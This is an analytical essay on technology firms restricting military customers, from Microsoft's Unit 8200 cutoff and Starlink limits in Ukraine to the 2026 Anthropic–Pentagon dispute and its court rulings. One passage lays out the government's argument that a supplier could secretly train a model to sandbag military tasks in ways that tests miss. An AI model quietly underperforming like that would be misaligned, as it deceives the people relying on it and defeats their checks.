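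Google kept its other military business. A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai listed cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare among the work that would continue. Google did not entirely leave Maven either. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that another contractor would take over Google's work and run some of it on the company's ordinary cloud service, without its specialised AI tools. By the end of that year, according to Business Insider, Palantir had taken up the project. Google's departure may have delayed the software, but the Pentagon had its targeting platform by the time the war with Iran began.

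### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had to find out what its customer was doing after an alleged breach of its terms. On 6 August 2025, two Israeli outlets and the Guardian published a joint investigation, which appeared in English as +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. It reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. The unit hoped to store "a million calls an hour" on Azure.

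The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. Three of the intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

According to the leaked documents, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, which +972 Magazine equates to about 200 million hours of audio. That figure is converted from the storage size, not counted from calls, and assumes 57.5 megabytes an hour. This is about the size of a music file of that length, and a phone network can compress speech to a tenth of it. The magazine acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The evidence that the data included phone calls comes from the people the reporters interviewed,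 not from the volume stored.

Microsoft had already reviewed its Israeli military business once. In a statement first issued in May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. It conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what happened in Israel's government cloud, which other companies supply. After the August article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again, with help from technical consultants.

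The investigators didn't open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers that it won't. They used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, according to the company president's message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). Such records can show how much a customer stores, in which country, and which AI services it buys. They can't show whether a file contains a phone call or a weather map, though an engineer's email might. The review found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services.

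The first review had also drawn on staff and documents but found nothing wrong, probably because the investigators did not yet know where to look. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. A subscription is an account with its own bill and permissions, so a supplier can close one and leave the others running. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company's final report on the affair, adds that the ministry had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The company continued to supply the ministry with software, cloud services and translation, and to help protect Israel from cyberattacks.

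GeekWire, citing the Guardian, reports that Unit 8200 appeared to have already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions. In The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, military officials said the unit had backed everything up beforehand and lost no information.

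Those officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, and a later court case casts some doubt on their account. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026) describes the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan man accused of joining the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, collected 50 recordings from his phone lines and gave six to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative wrote in a document for the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. The defence has asked the court to stop authenticating the copies, and the outlet knew of no ruling. This is one small outlet's account of court papers, and the copies still exist. But if it is accurate, a measure against one military unit also affected another agency and a criminal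 prosecution abroad.

### What happened to Microsoft afterwards

In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli branch was leaving after headquarters had investigated the branch's work with the defence ministry. The investigators looked at other units' use of Azure and whether local managers had been open about it. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, published the same day, notes that Microsoft had taken no further measures against the military or the ministry as a whole. Company sources also denied Globes' claim that the French branch would run the Israeli one.

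The ministry has meanwhile reduced its dependence on Microsoft. Globes cites estimates that the ministry's computing units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. Microsoft and the ministry were due to renew their contract at the end of 2026, probably on a smaller scale. Amazon and Google hold Israel's Nimbus contract, and people in the industry believe its terms make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally. If so, the ministry responded to Microsoft's cutoff by moving to suppliers that are less able to cut it off.

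Microsoft has promised to improve its checks on national-security contracts before signing them and to review sensitive projects as circumstances change. It is also examining how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. It doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that an engineer with an Israeli clearance may know what a customer is doing and be forbidden to tell headquarters. OpenAI's cleared engineers might similarly be unable to tell their managers.

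### Starlink over Ukraine

SpaceX, the company behind Starlink, has restricted military use mainly by location. It began providing Starlink service to Ukraine in February 2022, days after the Russian invasion. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage towards Crimea so that explosive naval drones could reach the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused, and later argued that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. SpaceX had never activated coverage in that area, and service in most of Ukraine continued.

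In July 2025, Reuters reported that, according to its sources, Musk had ordered engineers in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. By its account, at least 100 terminals lost their connection, reconnaissance drones lost contact and artillery units struggled to aim. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, but it has acknowledged a narrower restriction. In early 2023, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

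Russian use proved harder to stop. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Starlink has never officially been sold in Russia, but reports emerged in 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals imported through third countries and registered to front men. Soldiers used them to access the internet at the front and relay pictures from drones. SpaceX already limited coverage by area, and *Russian drones use Starlink, but Ukraine has plan to block their Internet* quotes Musk's assurance in February 2024 that the satellites "will not close the link in Russia". These limits did little to stop Russian use inside Ukraine, where Russian and Ukrainian soldiers were using the same equipment a few kilometres apart.

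By the end of 2025, Russian forces were mounting satellite terminals on drones that could hit targets 80 kilometres behind the lines. The satellite link let operators steer the drones in real time, and Ukrainian jamming had little effect on it. According to Unmanned Airspace, Musk answered a request for help from Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's defence minister, on 30 January 2026, and said on 1 February that SpaceX's countermeasures had probably worked.

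One measure was a speed limit. The Record, citing a Ukrainian military outlet, puts it provisionally at about 75 kilometres an hour, slower than Russian strike drones usually fly. The other was a "whitelist" of approved terminals. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, Fedorov announced that only verified terminals would work in Ukraine. Military units could register through a separate, secure channel without disclosing their account details.

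The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that the block was already weakening Russia's ability to attack Ukrainian supply lines. Russia had no comparable satellite network to switch to, whereas Unit 8200 could choose among several large cloud companies.

### Why speed and identity are easier to restrict than purpose

A satellite network needs a terminal's location to choose a satellite and aim a beam at the terminal. Two positions a few seconds apart give the terminal's speed. The terminal must also identify itself so that the company can bill the customer. SpaceX therefore collects each terminal's location, speed and identity as it provides the service, without reading any messages.

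Position measurements don't have to be very precise to distinguish a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour from a terminal in a trench. At 75 kilometres an hour, a terminal covers about 208 metres in ten seconds. If each position is wrong by up to five metres, the measured distance is off by at most ten metres, or about 5%.

None of these facts shows what the connection is for. A speed limit also cuts off an ambulance on a motorway and Ukraine's own fast drones, unless SpaceX exempts them. It doesn't cut off a stationary terminal relaying drone pictures from a Russian dugout, or slow ground robots and some heavy drones, which stay under the limit. The register deals with many of these cases by recording who owns each terminal, since in a war the owner's side is a fair guide to the purpose. It will still miss a captured terminal that nobody has reported, or one that a Ukrainian has registered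 on a Russian's behalf.

A Starlink terminal does not work without SpaceX's satellites, so black-market buyers depend on the company as much as lawful buyers do. DJI could not cut off users of its drones in the same way because the drones fly without contacting the company.

Microsoft also relied on account records to judge use, because it could not search Unit 8200's files for intercepted calls. It closed the subscriptions that those records linked to the calls. This method works well when forbidden and permitted tasks run on separate accounts, but badly on a platform such as Maven, where an officer may use one account both to find a target and to plan a fuel delivery. A supplier that wants to be able to withdraw from one task should therefore require a separate account for it from the start, and a clause forbidding the customer to move the task to another account. The customer could still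 break that rule, but a sudden rise in another account's storage would give the supplier a reason to ask questions.

### When the government decides

In March 2025, the US government cut off Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images. Maxar, the American company that took them, did not make the decision. It sells imagery to the US government, which shares it with partners through a programme called Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery. After President Trump quarrelled with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, at the White House on 28 February, the administration paused military aid and intelligence sharing. On 7 March, Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in the programme.

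The US administration wanted to pressure Ukraine to negotiate. Ukraine had not misused the pictures, and the administration didn't claim that it had. Maxar's satellites kept working, and its other customers kept their access. Ukraine could still turn to European allies and to a Finnish company's radar satellite, whose images a Ukrainian charity had paid for in 2022, though radar images can't fully replace photographs. On 11 March the United States agreed to resume sharing intelligence, and Ukraine's access returned soon afterwards.

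Limiting Maxar's own discretion would not have helped Ukraine, because the account belonged to the US government's programme. A customer that depends on an ally's contract needs both the ally and the supplier to promise not to cut off access.

### The cases compared

| Case | What prompted it | What the decision-maker knew | What stopped | What continued | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
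| Google and Maven, 2018–19 | Staff protest | The project's purpose; nobody alleged a breach | Google's AI work, when the contract expired | Other military work and, reportedly, basic cloud service for Maven | Turned to Palantir |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Press investigation | Storage use, internal documents and messages | Certain storage and AI subscriptions | Most services to the ministry | Reportedly planned a move to Amazon |
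| Starlink and Ukraine, 2022 | Operations near Crimea and, reportedly, in Kherson | Terminal locations and, for Crimea, Ukraine's own request | Coverage in particular areas | Service elsewhere in Ukraine | Had no equal substitute |
| Starlink and Russia, 2026 | A request from Ukraine | Terminals on Russian drones | Fast-moving and unregistered terminals | Registered terminals | Had no equal substitute |
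| Satellite imagery and Ukraine, 2025 | US pressure on Ukraine | No misuse alleged | Ukrainian accounts in a US programme | Other customers' access | Used other sources until access returned |

The Pentagon and Unit 8200 could replace what they lost, and the cut-offs seem to have done them little military harm. Users who lost Starlink had no substitute, and the loss affected the fighting within days. A cut-off therefore has the most effect on users who cannot replace the service, who are also the users it is most likely to endanger.

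### What staff protest achieved

Employees at Google and Microsoft used similar methods with different results. Google's staff got what they asked for in about two months. At Microsoft, a group called No Azure for Apartheid interrupted company events through much of 2025, including a speech by chief executive Satya Nadella. Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud* reports five dismissals connected with the protests. In July, 60 investors demanded a review of how the company monitors misuse. They could embarrass the management, but their $80 million in shares, a few thousandths of one per cent of Microsoft, was too small a stake to outvote it.

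The pressure led to the first review, which cleared the company. Microsoft acted only after the press published specific allegations backed by leaked documents. Ynet describes the company as "pushed into a corner" by the Guardian's investigation. Protest may have made the company more willing to act on the evidence, but employees, and perhaps former ones, probably had more effect by telling reporters things that headquarters didn't know or hadn't pursued. Microsoft seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it now lets staff use an internal portal to report concerns anonymously about how its technology is used.

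Protest had much less influence at Google by 2026, when the company signed its classified contract despite objections from its own researchers. The contract disputed in 2018 was small, and Google had few military ambitions at the time. A company that regards the Pentagon as a major customer has more to lose by giving in to protesters.

### Whether a supplier should have an off-switch

The reported outage in Kherson is the best argument against letting a private company control whether an army keeps its service. Ukrainian soldiers had planned an advance around Starlink, a commercial service, and lost it while they were fighting because one man, Elon Musk, whom no Ukrainian had elected, decided to cut it off. The Pentagon fears that a supplier of AI models could do the same to it. In March 2025 Musk promised on social media that Starlink would never turn off its terminals, however much he disagreed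 with Ukraine's policy, but an army cannot enforce such a promise.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, warns that security agencies may eventually stop relying on private firms, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. The Israeli ministry's move to Amazon and Google suggests that agencies may also choose firms that have promised not to cut them off. Either response leaves suppliers with less influence over the next customer. Berger also asks where a company that cuts off a customer would stop. If the company objects to the surveillance itself, and not only to its cloud's part in it, it might also have to worry about the unit's use of Word and Excel.

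One argument for letting suppliers cut off military users is that they otherwise have no quick remedy when a user breaks the terms. Anthropic, for example, cannot cut off the models it has installed on classified networks. It could sue, but a court might take years, and Berger observes that judges in many democracies defer to the government on national security. He doubts that an intelligence agency under pressure after a failure like that of 7 October will restrain itself, and concludes that technology companies may be among the few outside checks left.

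That reply is convincing for Unit 8200. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, the company had evidence of a breach, and the services it disabled were for storage and analysis. The reply is weaker for a communications link, because cutting one off first harms the soldiers or civilians using it that day. Its strength also depends on the supplier's aim. Microsoft succeeded if it wanted to stop hosting the recordings, even if the customer had already moved them elsewhere, but switching off one cloud service was never likely to end the surveillance, if that was the goal.

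Giving a customer notice before cutting it off involves a similar trade-off. Seven weeks of public investigation gave Unit 8200 plenty of time to copy its data, but an immediate block might have cut off access to evidence or to intelligence about a planned attack. A contract can ease this trade-off by letting the supplier freeze new uploads and analysis at once while the customer keeps read-only access for a fixed period. An independent reviewer with the right clearance could then check a sample of the files, which neither Microsoft nor its lawyers could do.

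A supplier of a live service does much less harm if it sets the limit before anyone relies on the service. Ukraine's commanders were angry about the missing coverage near Crimea, but they could have planned around a boundary they knew about. If Reuters is right, the troops near Kherson had no chance to plan.

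## When the government customer refuses the restriction

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a danger. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it for top-secret work. The dispute began when the Pentagon asked for the same product without the restrictions.

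### From the first talks to the deadline

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.

From 4 December, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The court describes the private talks as consistently respectful. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

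The public argument was harsher. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the memo requiring "any lawful use" clauses. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February 2026. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government did not dispute Heck's account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would stop anyone affiliated with the Pentagon from partnering with it and designate it a supply chain risk,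 a finding that excludes a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds.

As an alternative, Hegseth mentioned the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. The government would have declared Anthropic essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is doubtful that the act allows this, because a company that has to fill defence orders first normally still supplies its usual product. In practice, Anthropic could have complied easily, since its two limits existed only in the contract and the model would not have needed retraining.

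The court later treated the two threats as inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was indispensable and the other that it was dangerous. Strictly speaking, both could be true, since an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and that dependence makes the distrust more serious. But if Hegseth really feared that Anthropic might tamper with its models, it would have been odd to force the company to deliver more of them.

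On 26 February, Amodei wrote in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. He also wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on his social network, Truth Social, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

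A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that ban would have stopped a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from hosting Claude for anyone, including a hospital or a bank. Yet Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

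The formal findings came afterwards. On 2 March, Michael wrote the four-page memo that the court calls the government's entire rationale. Hegseth signed the determinations the next day under both 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a 2010 law covering the Pentagon's national security systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

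### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues from the principle that elected authorities, not a supplier, decide how American forces fight. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier selling an essential system while keeping control over its lawful military uses.

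The department also denies any interest in the uses Anthropic fears, which a Pentagon spokesman described in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026) as mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the department might lose little by promising to avoid them, though a word as vague as "mass" could still leave an officer unsure during an operation what the promise forbids.

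More limits might follow these two. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Each new limit would be harder for the Pentagon to refuse than the one before, because more of its work would by then depend on the model.

The government's most distinctive argument, made to the San Francisco court, was that Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivery to suit its own views on morality and policy, whatever the contract said. The company could, for instance, train the next Claude to give slightly worse help with drones, perhaps by leaving the best option off a list. An inspector might find an ordinary software backdoor in the code, but this behaviour would be spread across the model's weights, and the Pentagon's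 tests might not include the questions that reveal it. A company could even produce the behaviour unintentionally, by training a model on principles that conflict with military work.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected to autonomous killing because it thought Claude would make mistakes, and Amodei told Michael that the model could not do the task reliably enough given the consequences of an error. Choosing the right target 99 times in 100 would be impressive accuracy for office work, but at the pace of the first day of the Iran war, which had more than 1,000 targets, it would mean about ten wrong attacks a day. In an email of 15 January, Amodei presented the company's proposals as based on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not as second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise.

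The company's argument about surveillance was that AI changes what is possible in ways "that existing law was not written to address". For a long time, a shortage of analysts limited what an agency could do with the records it could lawfully obtain. A model that reads millions of them removes that limit without any change in the law. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a problem even for an agency that wants to obey the rules.

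The first argument supports a limit only until tests show that a model is reliable enough, and the second only until Congress passes adequate law. A clause naming those conditions would have been easier for the Pentagon to accept, because it would have made the limits temporary and given the department a way to remove them. Anthropic weakened this position by also saying that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A customer cannot test for those values or predict what they will rule out next, which makes Swingle's warning about new red lines plausible.

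Anthropic has a good answer to the charge that it might tamper with its models. It stated its objections openly, kept to its contract and offered to help the Pentagon replace it. A company that planned to degrade its product in secret would have done better to sign the Pentagon's terms and say nothing. If the government punishes a supplier for objecting, other suppliers will learn to hide their objections, and the Pentagon will know less about which of them it can trust.

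### The San Francisco ruling

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on almost every claim. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a diary of the July hearing, Parloff (2026) calls the designation unprecedented.

The main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. A company making this claim has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then has to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

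Lin relied heavily on the government's own words to assess its motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin did not accept this. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, although the same restrictions had been in force for two years. By the government's own account, a secretly altered model was a danger whatever the contract said, so accepting the terms would not have been enough for Anthropic to escape the designation.

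The government also argued that it would not have kept negotiating in March if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought the evidence supported the opposite conclusion. Officials seemed willing to make a deal quietly once they had made a public example of the company, which suggested that they minded the criticism more than the contract terms.

Courts give the government more freedom to restrict the speech of its own employees and contractors than that of the public, weighing its interests as an employer or customer against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because banning third parties from trading with Anthropic goes well beyond managing a contract. Lin also held that the government would have failed the test if it had applied. If the Pentagon had simply let the contract lapse, Anthropic's case would have been much harder to win. Lin's March order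 expressly left the department free to move to other suppliers.

Lin also found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before imposing the ban. The main concern in the memo, that the company could switch Claude off during an operation, rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could have corrected quickly. Lin drew on a decision that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had issued nine days earlier. The court held that Hesai, which the government had listed as a "Chinese military company", had a legal interest in its reputation and its eligibility for government contracts.

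The designation also failed under the 2010 law, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The law also does not let the government stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with a designated company. The government conceded making procedural errors. Anthropic lost one broad claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

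### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the second designation in the D.C. Circuit, because cases under the 2018 act go directly there. It filed that petition on the same day as the San Francisco suit. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the petition. Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, shows that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war.

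The hearing on 19 May suggested that the government's argument would prevail. Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that even without the "crazy rhetoric" and the worry about a kill switch, the government would still have an unpredictable model. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Kelly Dunbar, for Anthropic, answered that a government that didn't trust the model could simply stop buying it. Swingle said the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly.

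On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion, No. 26-1049, which Katsas wrote and Rao joined. They held that the department "had ample support" for concluding that the "continued integration" of Claude posed a risk the act covers. In their view, the defense secretary was responsible for weighing the dangers of a new technology, and Hegseth had broken neither the act nor the Constitution.

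The word "continued" matters because a department that keeps using Claude will keep installing new versions, and Anthropic shapes each of them through training. An installed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot reach it, so the majority's conclusion makes most sense as a judgement about those later versions. That conclusion is also hard to confine to Anthropic, because only the government's distrust distinguishes it from other suppliers. Every AI company trains its own models, and the government had conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the rest.

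Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, and she based her dissent on the act's definition of a supply chain risk. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but that would support the majority, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts had the same company and largely the same events before them, but they applied different laws to different orders.

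| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the 2018 act |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| View of the government's motive | Punishment for public criticism | No breach of the Constitution |
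| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The 2018 act's use of "any person" instead of the older law's "adversary" explains much of the result. The act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. But Congress could have repeated "adversary" if it had wanted the same limit.

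The wording explains less about the constitutional findings, on which the courts simply disagreed. Lin looked at what officials had said and done that week, including the order that reached agencies and companies with no military role, and concluded that security was not the real reason. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, and judges have much stronger grounds to defer to a department deciding what to run on its own networks in wartime. Lin's approach seems better for judging why the government acted, but the majority's is easier to defend on whether a defence ministry must keep using software from a company it no longer trusts.

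The two rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but the government may not ban every agency from using it or require every defence contractor to join a boycott. A supplier that restricts how its technology is used therefore has some protection against being ruined in response, but almost none against losing the Pentagon as a customer.

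### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The main issue behind that complaint is whether the matter was as urgent as the Pentagon treated it. An official had negotiated for months and sent a friendly draft on the day the notice arrived, which makes it somewhat hard to explain why there was no time to write to Anthropic first and let it respond.

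The case was still open on 16 November. Four days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full appeals courts rehear few of the cases they are asked to. In San Francisco, the government had appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

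Anthropic and the government kept talking while they fought in court. On 7 April the company announced that it would make Mythos, a new model, available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei discussed it at the White House, in talks the company called "productive and constructive". According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around the same time. If they are right, part of the Pentagon was adopting one Anthropic model while the rest was removing another as a security risk. The talks had not settled the lawsuits by mid-November.

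### Rivals take the work

OpenAI announced its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Hegseth's order. In an internal memo that soon leaked, Amodei angrily called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Google followed with its own agreement on 27 April. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with Anthropic's competitors. SiliconANGLE counted seven companies and the Washington Examiner six.

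Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and nine weeks later he had signed them. Anthropic's refusal kept its own product out of the two uses, but it could not keep the uses from happening. For that, every capable supplier would have had to refuse. Suppose that seven companies could do the work and each had an 80% chance of holding to the same limit, independently of the others. The chance that all seven would hold is

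0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

The real chance is probably lower, because suppliers watch one another. Once one supplier accepts the government's terms, the next would lose more business by refusing and do less to prevent the restricted use.

The refusal may still have affected what rivals signed. It put surveillance and autonomous weapons on front pages, and OpenAI rewrote its surveillance clause three days later, after a public backlash. Without the quarrel, few people outside the industry would have read that clause. Google signed in April, when public attention had faded, and by most accounts accepted weaker terms. So a refusal seems to help most while the public is watching. A company that hopes to improve terms across the market would do well to publish the exact wording it wants before its competitors sign.

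A common standard could also make it easier for a company to insist on a restriction. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and so did four technology trade associations. But filing a brief does not commit anyone to refusing a contract, and OpenAI and Google each took the contract.

### How long a replacement takes

Agencies that used Claude as a separate office tool removed it quickly. Someone who drafts letters with one chatbot can usually switch to another the next day. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, blocked access immediately. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and by the end of that week the Treasury had stopped offering Anthropic's models to its staff.

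The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude because other firms had built it into the department's systems. US forces were using the model in the Iran war, and Palantir did not confirm the change of suppliers until October. The switch may have been finished earlier, but the department had officially planned to depend on Claude's developer for six months after declaring the company a security risk.

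That dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power in theory, but Anthropic did not use it, and doing so would have been unwise. Withholding support during a war would have confirmed the claims in Michael's memo, and Trump had already threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic. The threat also shows how badly the Pentagon needed Anthropic's cooperation during the exit. Both sides would have been better off if the original contract had included a transition clause that set a fixed period of continued service at agreed prices and kept the existing limits in force until the end.

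### What the break cost

No public account gives the total cost to either side. Most of the figures come from people with a stake in them, and several are forecasts.

| Who bore it | What is known | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from lost contracts | The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, including one worth up to $200 million | A ceiling; the amount actually unpaid is not public |
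| Anthropic, from related business | A loss of 50–100% of revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 | The company's own forecast, if every measure had stayed in force |
| Anthropic, from worried customers | More than 100 business customers asked about the ban; one partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration | Undisputed in court, but without a total |
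| The Pentagon | Staff and contractors' time to remove and replace Claude; Palantir reports no effect on operations | No published cost, and Palantir had sold the system |
| Other agencies | Interrupted work, for instance on projects funded by the National Nuclear Security Administration | Agency instructions, not costs |

The government argued to Lin that Anthropic could hardly have suffered much, because its revenue had grown during the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had by then suspended the measures said to cause the harm. Her objection is sound, and it applies equally to Anthropic's forecast of billions in losses, which assumed that the measures would continue. Anthropic did lose a customer worth tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, and the boycott could have cost it far more.

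The ban also disrupted defence contractors, which had no part in the dispute. Their trade associations told the San Francisco court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some members had to rebuild products they sold to the government. Others did not know whether the ban covered work that Claude had already helped to produce. For example, a programmer might have used Claude two years earlier to write a few hundred lines of a logistics system, without anyone recording which lines.

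Contractors thus faced the same problem that suppliers have with use restrictions, but as customers who had to comply. According to MeriTalk, after the first rulings in the spring they could not use Claude in work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. A software firm might, for example, have 200 programmers, 20 of them on a Pentagon contract. To comply, it would have to keep those 20 from using Claude or borrowing code from the other 180, and be able to prove both. It might find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

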